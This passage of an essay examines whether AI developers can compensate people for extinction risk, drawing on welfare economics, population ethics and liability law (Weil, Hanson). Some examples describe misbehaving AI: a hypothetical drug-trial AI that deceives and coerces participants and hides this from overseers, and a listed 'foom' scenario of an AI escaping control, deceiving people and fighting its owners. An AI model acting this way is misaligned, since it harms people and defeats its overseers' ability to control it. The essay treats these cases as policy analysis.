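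Prevention has an advantage over compensation here, because safety research could make everyone safer at once, while transfers can't make everyone richer. If the company had $27,000 for each person, the shopkeeper might reasonably ask it to spend the money on lowering the risk instead of sending her a cheque.

### The day before and the day after

If the world can't produce enough before the risk, perhaps AI could produce it afterwards. The payment would then depend on success. The acceptance condition is the same for this payment and for cash in advance if the cash arrives late enough, although a payment that depends on success sounds much worse.

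Suppose the company pays her the evening before it switches on a dangerous system, leaving her no time to spend the money. If she dies the next morning, the money has done nothing for her, and if she lives, her consumption rises to *x*, so the offer is worth (1 − *p*) × *u*(*x*) to her. If the company is certain to keep its promise, an offer to pay the same sum the evening after is worth just as much, because she again consumes *x* only if she lives. She may prefer the earlier payment if she doesn't trust the company.

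A payment becomes more valuable than a promise only when she has time to enjoy it. Suppose she has forty years to live and the company raises her consumption ten years before the risk. She then has ten good years whatever happens, and thirty more if everyone survives. With the first utility function and a 10% risk, she accepts if

10 × *u*(*x*) + 0.9 × 30 × *u*(*x*) ≥ 40 × 6.

This requires about 1.95 times her present consumption, compared with three times if the extra money starts just before the risk. Her risk ceiling rises from about 14% to about 19%. Starting ten years early helps, but the extra goods then have to exist ten years before the technology that is supposed to supply them.

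### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones begins with a society that can run a powerful AI system for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He made up the 1% for illustration. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction then equals the 10% gain in consumption.

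A year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, society should stop running the system when the multiple reaches ten. With the first utility function, the multiple is 7*x* − 1, where *x* is consumption relative to today's, so it reaches ten when consumption is 57% higher than today. Society should therefore run the system for about four and a half years and accept a total extinction risk of 4%. With the logarithm, the multiple rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before it reaches ten. Society then runs the system for forty years and takes a one in three chance of killing everyone. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop at a multiple of five. Since the multiple is already six, society should never switch the system on under either function.

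In Jones's richer model, society faces a one-time extinction risk when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which he calls a singularity. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
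|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With relative risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 7.1%, half the shopkeeper's ceiling of one in seven. The ceiling is lower because people in this model get 2% richer every year without AI, so they have more to lose by gambling than the shopkeeper, whose consumption stayed the same if she refused. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also find that when relative risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

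These cut-offs apply to a planner who adds up everyone's utility. Such a planner might accept a risk that many individuals, especially the rich, would refuse. In the model, everyone also gets an equal share of the gains. If most of the new output went to a few shareholders, the shopkeeper would bear the same risk for a much smaller gain.

Jones's planner also sees no difference between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and want lower cut-offs. The difference also matters for compensation, as it did in the comparison of the roulette wheel and the bomb.

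### Could longer lives make up for the risk?

In the right-hand columns of the table, AI halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With relative risk aversion of 2, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. No amount of money can raise the shopkeeper's utility above 7 in any one year, but the model doesn't limit how many such years she can have.

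Caring more about the future strengthens this effect. Jones lowers the discount rate, which measures how much less people care about later years. The acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption alone then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats longer lives as the main gain from superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and without radical change everyone now living will die within a few decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

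In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy becomes about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If medicine adds only 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit is 33%.

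Taking the 97% risk would raise the average number of years left, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to accept it. A critic of Bostrom's argument imagines a deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and extends the lives of the other 3%. If the survivors live 1,400 years, the average is 42 years per person, slightly better than 40. Hardly anyone would call that deal acceptable.

The figure also depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom later uses a discount rate of 3% a year as a middle value. Applying that rate to his simplest model lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they hardly count.

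People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining lifespan and tails killed them immediately. He allows for this with a relative risk aversion of 0.26 for years of life, a typical figure from health economics. Someone with this level of risk aversion would refuse the coin toss but, without discounting, would still accept a risk of up to about 93% for 1,400 years. The most risk she would accept would be low again only if her attitude to years of life were much more like the shopkeeper's attitude to money.

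A more serious objection to the 97% figure is that it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom makes this point himself, and most of his paper is about when to build it. Suppose that ten years of safety research would reduce the risk to 5%. A person with an average of 40 years left has about a 78% chance of living through those ten years, so by waiting she can expect about 1,045 years of life. Building now gives her more than that only if the present risk is below about 25%. The option of waiting therefore lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 25%, even though she values her life just as much. A developer that takes a 50% risk today can't justify it by saying that never building superintelligence would be worse.

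In Bostrom's models, the best delay is often a few months or years. People keep dying during a delay, and waiting is pointless if the risk isn't falling. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best policy is never to launch. He tends to favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing before using it fully, because researchers can learn most about a system's dangers once they have the system.

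The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with eight years left and a 20-year-old with sixty years left might each gain twenty years from better medicine. The older person gains life expectancy at any extinction risk below 71%, and the younger one only below 25%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. The company can't give them different dates, and if it launches early to help the 80-year-old, the 20-year-old bears a risk that the extra years don't make up for.

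Some readers object that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what people want. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online version of the paper, one reader mentions that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who would benefit if superintelligence came sooner. This is a fair answer about when to build it, but a weaker one about whether extinction is worse than the deaths of the individuals in it. Scheffler's examples suggest that many people would give up some years of their own lives so that others could live after them. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, rejects the paper more strongly, calling its support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

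Longer lives are still the best offer an AI company could make, because they are the only benefit in these models large enough to outweigh a substantial risk. A company can pay the shopkeeper $10,000 in advance, but she can live to 2300 only if AI development succeeds. If the catastrophe happens, she will have had neither the extra years nor anything in their place.

### Promises to share the gains

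OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to using any influence it gains over the deployment of artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all. It specifies no sum or date. The benefits would begin only once the technology was in use, so people who died in a catastrophe at its launch would get nothing from the commitment.

A more exact promise would have the same problem. When Nate Soares proposed that developers pay everyone in advance for the risk of extinction, one reader saw a loophole. Suppose a developer plans to keep 10% of the universe after building superintelligence and leave 90% to everyone else. Told to pay for the risk, it offers to keep only 9%. The extra 1% would be worth far more than any payment governments are likely to demand, but the developer has only changed its plan for a hypothetical future and carries on as before.

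The reader also saw a problem with refusing such offers. Suppose a project has a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. Most people might gladly accept that gamble for nothing, but a developer who had to pay for the risk in advance might be unable to afford it. By the OECD's worldwide figure, the risk would cost about $82 trillion, nearly two thirds of a year's world output.

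Soares agreed that his proposal left too much unspecified, but said he was defending only the principles behind it: developers who can't cover the loss are in effect stealing from everyone else, and they would have to pay individuals beforehand. This leaves open whether a promised share of the future could count as part of the price, but it puts the burden on the developer to show that people have received something.

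The loophole matters even if the shopkeeper believes the promise. Just before the risk is taken, a promise she is sure of may be worth as much to her as cash, but they affect the developer differently. If the developer pays $100 billion in advance, the money is gone whatever happens. If it promises $100 billion on success, it expects to pay $99 billion when the risk is 1% and only $50 billion when the risk is 50%. The promise gets cheaper as the project gets more dangerous, which is the opposite of what Soares wanted.

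Soares suggested in his original essay that developers could borrow against their success. A loan would be a better test than a promise, because lenders have to hand over money and will get it back only if the world survives. A lender who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% would want at least $111 back for every $100, before any interest, and one who thinks it is 50% would want $200. The shopkeeper could spend her share of the money at once, but the lenders, who face the same risk of extinction as she does, would have less to spend until the developer repaid them.

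## Can earlier or later generations be compensated for extinction?

Later generations would not have to live through the risk, unlike the lenders who might finance a developer's payments. If AI succeeds, later generations may be rich enough to pay the people who bore the risk. If it kills everyone, they will never exist, and perhaps that gives them a claim to compensation. Past generations might also have a claim, because extinction would cut short what they worked for. The missing-recipient argument covers only the people who die and whoever might stand in for them, so it is incomplete if any other generation can pay or receive compensation.

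### People who are never born

Suppose that, without a catastrophe, the shopkeeper's daughter would have a son, Tom, in 2040, who would have a good life. If humans go extinct in 2035, Tom will never exist. The usual account of harm, like Nozick's test, compares how well off a person is with how well off he would otherwise be. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes David Heyd's view that this comparison makes no sense when one side of it is a world without the person. If Heyd is right, extinction can't make Tom worse off.

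Other philosophers treat non-existence as equal in value to a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On this view, Tom loses everything that would have made his life good. But Beard and Kaczmarek point out that this is a problem for contractualists, who let people reject principles that burden them, because almost everything people do affects who is born. If the daughter works late one evening in 2039, she may conceive a girl instead of Tom. Tom could object to her working late, and the girl could object to her going home on time. Someone could reject practically any principle, so nothing would be permissible.

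One can also accept that Tom loses something but deny that the loss matters. The philosopher Melinda Roberts holds that this kind of loss has moral weight only in an outcome where the person exists. On her view, a child born into misery suffers a loss that counts because the child exists, but Tom's loss doesn't count because it occurs only in an outcome where he doesn't exist.

A more basic difficulty is that Tom can receive compensation only in a world where he exists, and in that world extinction has not prevented his birth. If the AI company puts $10,000 in trust for the shopkeeper's grandchildren, Tom gets the money only if he is born, and then he has nothing to be compensated for. A better institution could not remove this obstacle. Creating Tom would prevent the loss instead of compensating for it.

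### Why this is not the non-identity problem

Tom's case resembles the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. In one of Parfit's examples, a community uses up its natural resources, so people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But conserving the resources would have changed who met whom and when couples conceived, so the people who suffer would never have been born. Like Wheeler, whose parents met because his grandfather lost a farm, they could not have had better lives. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say whom the community harmed.

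People in the depleted world can complain, but there is no world in which they are better off. Tom could have had a good life, but after extinction he does not exist and so cannot complain.

Some proposed solutions to the non-identity problem count a choice as wrong even if it is bad for nobody. Others identify a victim, and the difference between the two cases matters for these because the victim must exist. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, discusses a lax policy on radioactive waste that is convenient for people today. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, causing someone pain, disease or death harms that person even if he would never have existed otherwise. According to another solution, which appeals to rights, a couple who conceive a child under a contract to sell the child into slavery violate the child's right not to be a slave, even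 though they would not otherwise have had that child. In both solutions, the victim is someone to whom something bad happens, and nothing bad ever happens to Tom. A complete solution to the non-identity problem could therefore fail to identify any victim among the people whom extinction prevents from existing.

### Do possible people have a complaint?

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, destroy rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, based on Scanlon's contractualism. Under this theory, people can reject a principle only because of how it would affect someone, so the value of civilisation in itself doesn't count. She thinks people who are never born have no grounds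 to reject a principle because they bear no burdens.

On her account, everyone with a complaint is alive before the catastrophe, so a payment in advance could reach them all, though it might be too small. But her account implies that some extinctions would wrong nobody. If everyone happily agreed to have no more children and the last people died of old age without distress, neither of her reasons would apply. In practice, people would probably suffer a good deal in a world without young doctors and farmers, so she could still object to most realistic versions of this scenario.

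Beard and Kaczmarek give the best reply on Tom's behalf, developing an idea from a late paper by Parfit. They argue that existence can be good for a person without being better for him than non-existence. Tom is no worse off if he is never born, but other people have then failed to do something that would have been good for him. Finneron-Burns considers only burdens, but people also have an interest in benefits.

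Beard and Kaczmarek support this with the case of a child whose life would be worse than nothing. Most people think that creating such a child would wrong him, even though he has no interests unless somebody creates him. So a good or bad isn't irrelevant just because it comes with existence. To answer the problem about working late, they distinguish a claim to be better off from a claim to receive something good, and allow existing people's claims to take priority over Tom's, so that his mother can stay at the office.

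The case of the miserable child supports Tom's claim less than it seems to, because the child will exist and can complain about his pain. Finneron-Burns can accept that complaint and still ask who could make Tom's. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that their arguments wouldn't force a contractualist to change her mind. They show that contractualists may recognise claims like Tom's, but not that Tom has one. If he has one, it is a claim to be born, which people can meet by preventing extinction but not by making a payment.

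### A loss that belongs to nobody

Many philosophers think the absence of future people is bad even if it is bad for no one. On the total theory, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, whoever has it. If humanity would otherwise produce another trillion people with 50 units of wellbeing each, extinction would prevent 50 trillion units. The loss from the deaths of people now alive would be tiny by comparison.

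Other theories give different answers. The average theory judges outcomes by wellbeing per person. If everyone up to now has averaged 50 units and the next trillion people would have averaged 40, extinction keeps the average from falling. Greaves notes that people who care much more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness may not regard extinction as bad, and that some people would welcome it because of what humans do to animals.

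The total theory implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, objects that a dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, although losing the dystopia would hardly be terrible. The size of the loss also depends on what would have happened later. If another catastrophe would soon have killed everyone, preventing the first one saves much less. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* models 20 scenarios for the value of reducing extinction risk, and that value is astronomical only in some.

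Nobody can claim compensation for this loss, however large it is, but something could still replace what was lost. Greaves mentions that AI might displace humanity and then create huge numbers of beings with good lives. On the total theory, those beings could supply the missing 50 trillion units and so make up the whole impersonal loss. But this would not compensate any of the victims, because the shopkeeper and everyone else who died would still be dead and would have received nothing.

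### Funds for people who will exist

Governments and companies already put money aside for later generations. Norway saves much of its oil revenue in a national fund so that later Norwegians share in the proceeds. In 1982 the US Congress set up a fund, financed by a fee on nuclear electricity, to pay for the permanent disposal of nuclear waste.

Suppose a company buries waste today and puts $1 million into a fund that earns 2% a year after inflation. The fund grows to about $7 million in a hundred years and $380 million in three hundred. If the waste then leaks into a town's water, the trustees can pay for clean water, doctors and lost wages.

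They don't need to know in advance who will live in the town. The townspeople may exist only because of the decision to bury the waste. If so, Nozick's test would give them no compensation as long as their lives were worth living. On Harman's view, their illness is still a harm, and the fund can pay for treatment.

The $380 million is valuable only if there are people to produce goods and people to use them. A fund mostly owns shares and bonds, which are claims on what others will make. If humanity dies out in year 299, there will be no trustees, doctors or patients. The waste will leak into the town's water, but no one will be there to get ill, so the fund will pay and owe nothing.

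A similar fund set up by an AI company could not compensate later generations for extinction. If humanity had died out, there would be no one to pay, and if it had survived, the people paid would not be victims of extinction. For them, the money may be a welcome gift, or compensation for a smaller harm such as polluted water. A fund could do more after a catastrophe that left a few hundred survivors, provided it held seeds, tools and medicines. Shares in companies whose staff were dead would be useless to them.

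### Unfinished business with the past

Past people existed, so they are easier to imagine as claimants than Tom. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* bases its argument on a case about a liver transplant. Jeff is dying through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift.

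Kaczmarek and Beard generalise from this case. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that goes beyond duty, reasonably expecting it to let other people achieve a greater good. On their Unfinished Business Account, those people wrong the benefactor if they fail to promote that good. Reformers and soldiers have given up their livelihoods and lives for future generations. If humanity died out, much of what they made possible would never happen.

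Finneron-Burns responds by imagining a different gift. She gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and they renovate their kitchen instead. She thinks they haven't betrayed her trust, because they never agreed to her plan. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray her trust but may have a good enough reason, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They think obligations to the past are limited, since no benefactor can oblige others to sacrifice more than he did.

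People will probably feel more strongly about Jeff's case than about the kitchen. The neighbours at least got something they badly wanted, whereas Jeff used up ten years of Michael's life to gain four months. A company that caused extinction through carelessness would be more like Jeff than the neighbours.

*Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* also challenges the assumption that people benefit from coming into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that their argument requires only that such benefits are possible, not that anyone has a claim to them. The complaint belongs to the reformer, whose sacrifice would have been more worthwhile if later people had lived good lives.

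Kaczmarek and Beard also argue from gratitude. Most people now alive would never have been born if nuclear war had broken out during the Cold War, so they are not better off than they would otherwise have been. Yet it seems right for them to be grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders during a false alarm. They take this as a sign that existence can benefit us. The argument is suggestive, but someone could also be grateful to Petrov simply because he did something good.

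Kaczmarek and Beard treat worthwhileness as a matter of degree, so even if past people do have a complaint about extinction, they would lose only the unrealised part of the good their sacrifices were meant to bring about, and what they had already achieved would still count. Smallpox has killed nobody since 1978, and the people who worked to eradicate it would still have saved all those lives if humanity ended tomorrow.

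If extinction cut short the good that an earlier person's sacrifice would have done, somebody would have to make up for the lost part in another way before the catastrophe. Suppose a reformer's sacrifice would have benefited a hundred generations, but extinction comes after five. An AI company could give money to her cause today, so that people now alive benefited more from what she did. That would make her sacrifice somewhat more worthwhile, but it could hardly replace the benefits to the other ninety-five generations. A memorial would honour her without using anything she left, and it is disputed whether the dead can benefit.

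The account is also less clear about the risk of extinction than about certain extinction. If AI succeeded and gave later people long, rich lives, the reformer's sacrifice would be worth far more than she could have expected. She would have a serious complaint against a company that took the risk and caused extinction, but it doesn't follow that the company would have wronged her by taking the same risk if AI had succeeded.

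### Can later people pay earlier ones?

Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, explain how later generations can pass wealth to earlier ones. They imagine that the wind carries smog from Windward Island to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would pay their neighbours to produce less smog, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. Later generations seem equally unable to pay us.

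But suppose the Windward Islanders regularly float presents downwind. They can cut the smog and keep some of the presents as compensation. The Leeward Islanders then get fewer presents but cleaner air, and both islands can be better off. Similarly, people today leave their successors roads, cities and natural resources as well as greenhouse gases. They can spend less on roads and more on wind farms without consuming any less themselves.

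Even a selfish generation that left no gifts could be paid by later generations, because lives overlap. Today's workers can pay higher pensions to the old and later receive higher pensions from people not yet born. Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, stresses that real goods, not just money, have to change hands at each step.

Governments can make the same shift by selling bonds. Savers who buy the bonds have less to invest in ordinary projects, and the government spends the proceeds on clean energy and on compensating people who lose from higher fuel prices. Broome and Foley point out that both sides of a loan have to be alive, so this isn't literally borrowing from the future, as people often call it. Present savers lend the money, and future governments repay future people. The later generation gives something up because it inherits fewer roads and factories. Fifty years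 is a long time in bond markets, but climate change will unfold over several centuries, so Broome and Foley want a World Climate Bank, financed by carbon taxes and other public revenue, to issue bonds lasting up to 300 years.

They don't think that polluters deserve this compensation. If you pay someone to stop harming you, you may both gain, but the injustice remains. They recommend the scheme because national negotiators have refused for decades to accept a sacrifice. Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, replies that the argument depends on doubtful assumptions and could harm both present and future people.

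Broome himself found a further problem with the claim that nobody makes a sacrifice. It assumes that the same people will exist whatever we do, but climate policy changes who is born. He therefore proposes looking at the total resources left to later people, whoever they turn out to be. But if a policy leads to ten billion people with half a kilo of rice each, instead of five billion with a kilo each, the total is the same and they may be hungry. In *A World Climate Bank*, a response to the original proposal, Arrhenius makes this kind of objection and denies that such a scheme would spare everyone a sacrifice.

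### Who pays in each outcome?

In the climate proposal, later people pay earlier people to reduce a danger, whereas with AI they would pay them for having lived through one.

Suppose each person alive now consumes 80 units of goods before a risky AI launch and invests another 20 in homes and factories. Each unit invested gives the next generation three units. The next generation is the same size, produces 100 units per person by its own work, and gets another 100 if the launch succeeds. With no payment for the risk, each of its members consumes

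100 + 3 × 20 + 100 = 260.

The government could pay people before the launch by selling bonds worth 10 units per person and giving everyone 10 units to consume. Investment would fall from 20 to 10, and the next generation would have 230 units each. Or the government could keep investment at 20 and make the next generation pay an extra 30 units in pensions to each person who bore the risk.

| Scheme | Present people, if humanity survives | Next generation, if humanity survives | Present people, if everyone dies |
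|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 80 | 260 | 80 |
| Bonds before the launch | 90 | 230 | 90 |
| Higher pensions after the launch | 110 | 230 | 80 |

The figures for present people cover only what they consume before the launch and any extra pension. If everyone dies, they also lose the rest of their lives, and there is no next generation.

If humanity survives, the next generation pays 30 units per person under either scheme. With the bonds, it pays by inheriting less. Taxpayers also repay the bondholders' heirs, but that only moves goods within the generation. Its members still have more than the 160 units people would have had without the launch. Those would probably have been different people, so no particular person has gained 70 units.

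If everyone dies, the pensions are never paid, because they are a success-dependent benefit, like a promised share of AI's profits. The bonds have already given each person 10 extra units, but no later person has paid for them. The goods came from present savers, who bought bonds instead of building factories. Their bonds are now worthless, but the factories would have been worthless too, since nobody would have lived to use them. If the shopkeeper had no savings, her 10 units cost nobody anything in the end. If she bought the bonds with money she was saving for her daughter, she has received her own money back.

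The bonds therefore give people something before a fatal launch, which neither a pension nor a waste fund can do. But they compensate people only for living under the risk, and they can't pay much. Even if people stopped all investment, consumption would rise by only a quarter, from 80 to 100, and would fall once the factories wore out. By comparison, the shopkeeper in the earlier example wanted three times her usual consumption to accept a 10% risk.

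The government could instead spend the 10 units on making the launch safer, which would be closer to what Broome and Foley propose. The next generation would inherit less but be more likely to exist. Tom can't receive a payment, and money can give the reformer little of what she worked for, but a lower risk of extinction would improve the prospects of what each could claim. The bonds cost the AI developer nothing whichever way the government spends the money.

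## Can courts and insurers make developers pay before a catastrophe?

A court could make the developer bear the cost instead. But courts normally order payment after an accident, and after extinction there would be no claimant, court or solvent company. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should charge the developer for the catastrophe too.

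### Why ordinary damages don't deter extinction

Liability is supposed to make a company count other people's losses as its own. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected loss is $80 billion. The world should refuse this gamble, but the company's owners have a financial incentive to take it because they will never have to pay for extinction.

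Even in principle, developers wouldn't owe much for causing human extinction. Weil points out that American wrongful-death law is generally like English law on this point, so damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. He doubts that judges would take the rule that far, but he wants legislatures to change it.

Ordinary damages stop working at harms far smaller than extinction, because a company can't lose more than it has. Weil says liability policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, whose system might cause $200 billion of damage, choosing between three safety programmes. The table assumes that the developer must pay for any damage until its money runs out.

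| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of the disaster | Developer's average total cost | Society's average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer saves money by choosing the basic one. A company already facing ruin has even less to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer waiting for a huge judgment against it might "gamble for resurrection", taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

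### Weil's three parts

In accident cases, a victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Weil thinks victims of AI will struggle to do this because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so nobody can name the precaution the developer left out. He wants strict liability instead, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American law already applies strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite.

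Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent, as courts have held about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. He also thinks negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the company. The developer in the table would have a reason to buy the comprehensive programme if doing so might persuade a jury that it had been careful and owed nothing. This is a good argument about disasters with survivors who could sue, but it doesn't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a case and the developer would never need a defence.

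The second and most unusual part of the proposal is a new use of punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

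The developer was lucky that a system willing to deceive people revealed itself in a drug trial. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so the court awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The third part is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy. Weil hopes this will restrain executives who don't believe in the danger, because they would have to convince an insurer, whose business is to be cautious.

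### How large must the award be?

Weil's $2 billion award makes the developer pay for the whole catastrophic risk only if an accident like the drug trial was certain to happen. If the accident might not have happened, the award has to be larger, for the same reason that penalties for theft have to be larger when thieves are seldom caught.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a near miss. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, a low figure, the expected loss from extinction is

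8 billion × $1 million ÷ 1 million = $8 billion.

The developer pays only if there is a near miss, which happens one time in a hundred. For it to expect to pay $8 billion, the award has to be

$8 billion ÷ 0.01 = $800 billion.

Weil's own formula, in his *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can give this answer. A plaintiff's punitive award is

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

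*N* is the expected harm for which no one could collect damages, here $8 billion. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total ordinary damages expected from the system. The last fraction compares how closely different accidents are tied to the catastrophic risk, and it equals 1 if there is only one kind of accident.

If the near miss is the drug trial, the ordinary damages expected before deployment are 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Each participant's first fraction is then 1, so each of the hundred gets $8 billion and the total is $800 billion. But Weil suggests estimating *C*ₜ from the harm the system has done by the time its owner withdraws it. That would be $10 million, and the total award would fall to $8 billion. Since the developer would face this award only one time in a hundred, it would expect to pay $80 million for an $8 billion risk. To deter properly, courts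 would have to use the harm expected before deployment.

### Who could pay it?

Hardly anyone could pay an $800 billion award. It is 80 times the largest policies Weil describes. It is also more than American technology giants will spend on AI in 2026, which a Bloomberg headline cited by Ramakrishnan puts at over $700 billion. The size of the award depends heavily on how likely a near miss is.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed for a one-in-a-million extinction risk |
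|---|---|
| Certain | $8 billion |
| 1 in 2 | $16 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $80 trillion |

In principle, insurance replaces the uncertain award with a definite payment before deployment. An insurer that accepted these figures would charge the developer about $8 billion, plus its costs, to cover a 1% chance of owing $800 billion. The developer would then have a reason to lower the risk. But the insurer would need to have $800 billion, or its policy would be worth little.

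If a developer and its insurers can raise $100 billion between them, and the chance of a near miss is 1%, the developer expects to pay at most $1 billion. That is an eighth of the $8 billion expected loss it should be counting. Courts could charge it in full only for extinction risks below one in eight million. Even if a near miss were certain, they could do so only for risks below one in 80,000. AI researchers often discuss risks of 1% or more, and a 1% risk has an expected loss of $80 trillion.

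Weil concedes in the AXRP interview that the award would be too big if the chance of catastrophe had been as high as 50%. Based on the arithmetic, the problem seems to begin at far smaller risks. At those risk levels, his proposal would work mainly through the insurance requirement, stopping developers from deploying a system rather than making them pay for its risk.

### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a similar scheme earlier, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would be useful if the risk was high and cheap if it was low. He reasoned that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, in which the system tried to deceive or resist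 its owners and failed. He too called for strict liability and compulsory insurance, with damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*H* is the harm to the victims, lawmakers choose the numbers *M* and *F*, and *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven of the conditions concern what the AI was doing: improving itself, acting as an agent, handling a wide range of tasks, deceiving people intentionally, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control of itself, or stealing from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

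Suppose *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3. The drug trial caused $10 million of harm and meets perhaps three of the conditions, so the developer owes $20 million × 3³, or $540 million. If the trial met all eight, the developer would owe about $131 billion. To reach $800 billion with three conditions, *F* would have to be about 34.

Hanson's formula doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction, which makes it easier to apply but harder to justify. Weil says Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that the formula weights every condition equally, and that juries would still have plenty of discretion because many of the conditions are matters of degree. This seems right, though a jury can probably judge more reliably whether a system deceived people than whether its chance of killing everyone was one in a million or one in a thousand.

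Yudkowsky, the pessimist in Caplan's bet, said he could see Hanson's regime helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Another supporter, in an essay also called *Foom Liability*, wants the most ambitious AI companies to carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. That is closer to what insurers might be able to cover, but still far below $800 billion.

### What the money is for

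In the drug trial, the participants receive $20.1 million each for injuries worth $100,000. The shopkeeper faced the same risk of catastrophe but gets nothing. If the court divided the $2 billion among everyone on earth, she would get 25 cents. Even the $800 billion award would come to only $100 each.

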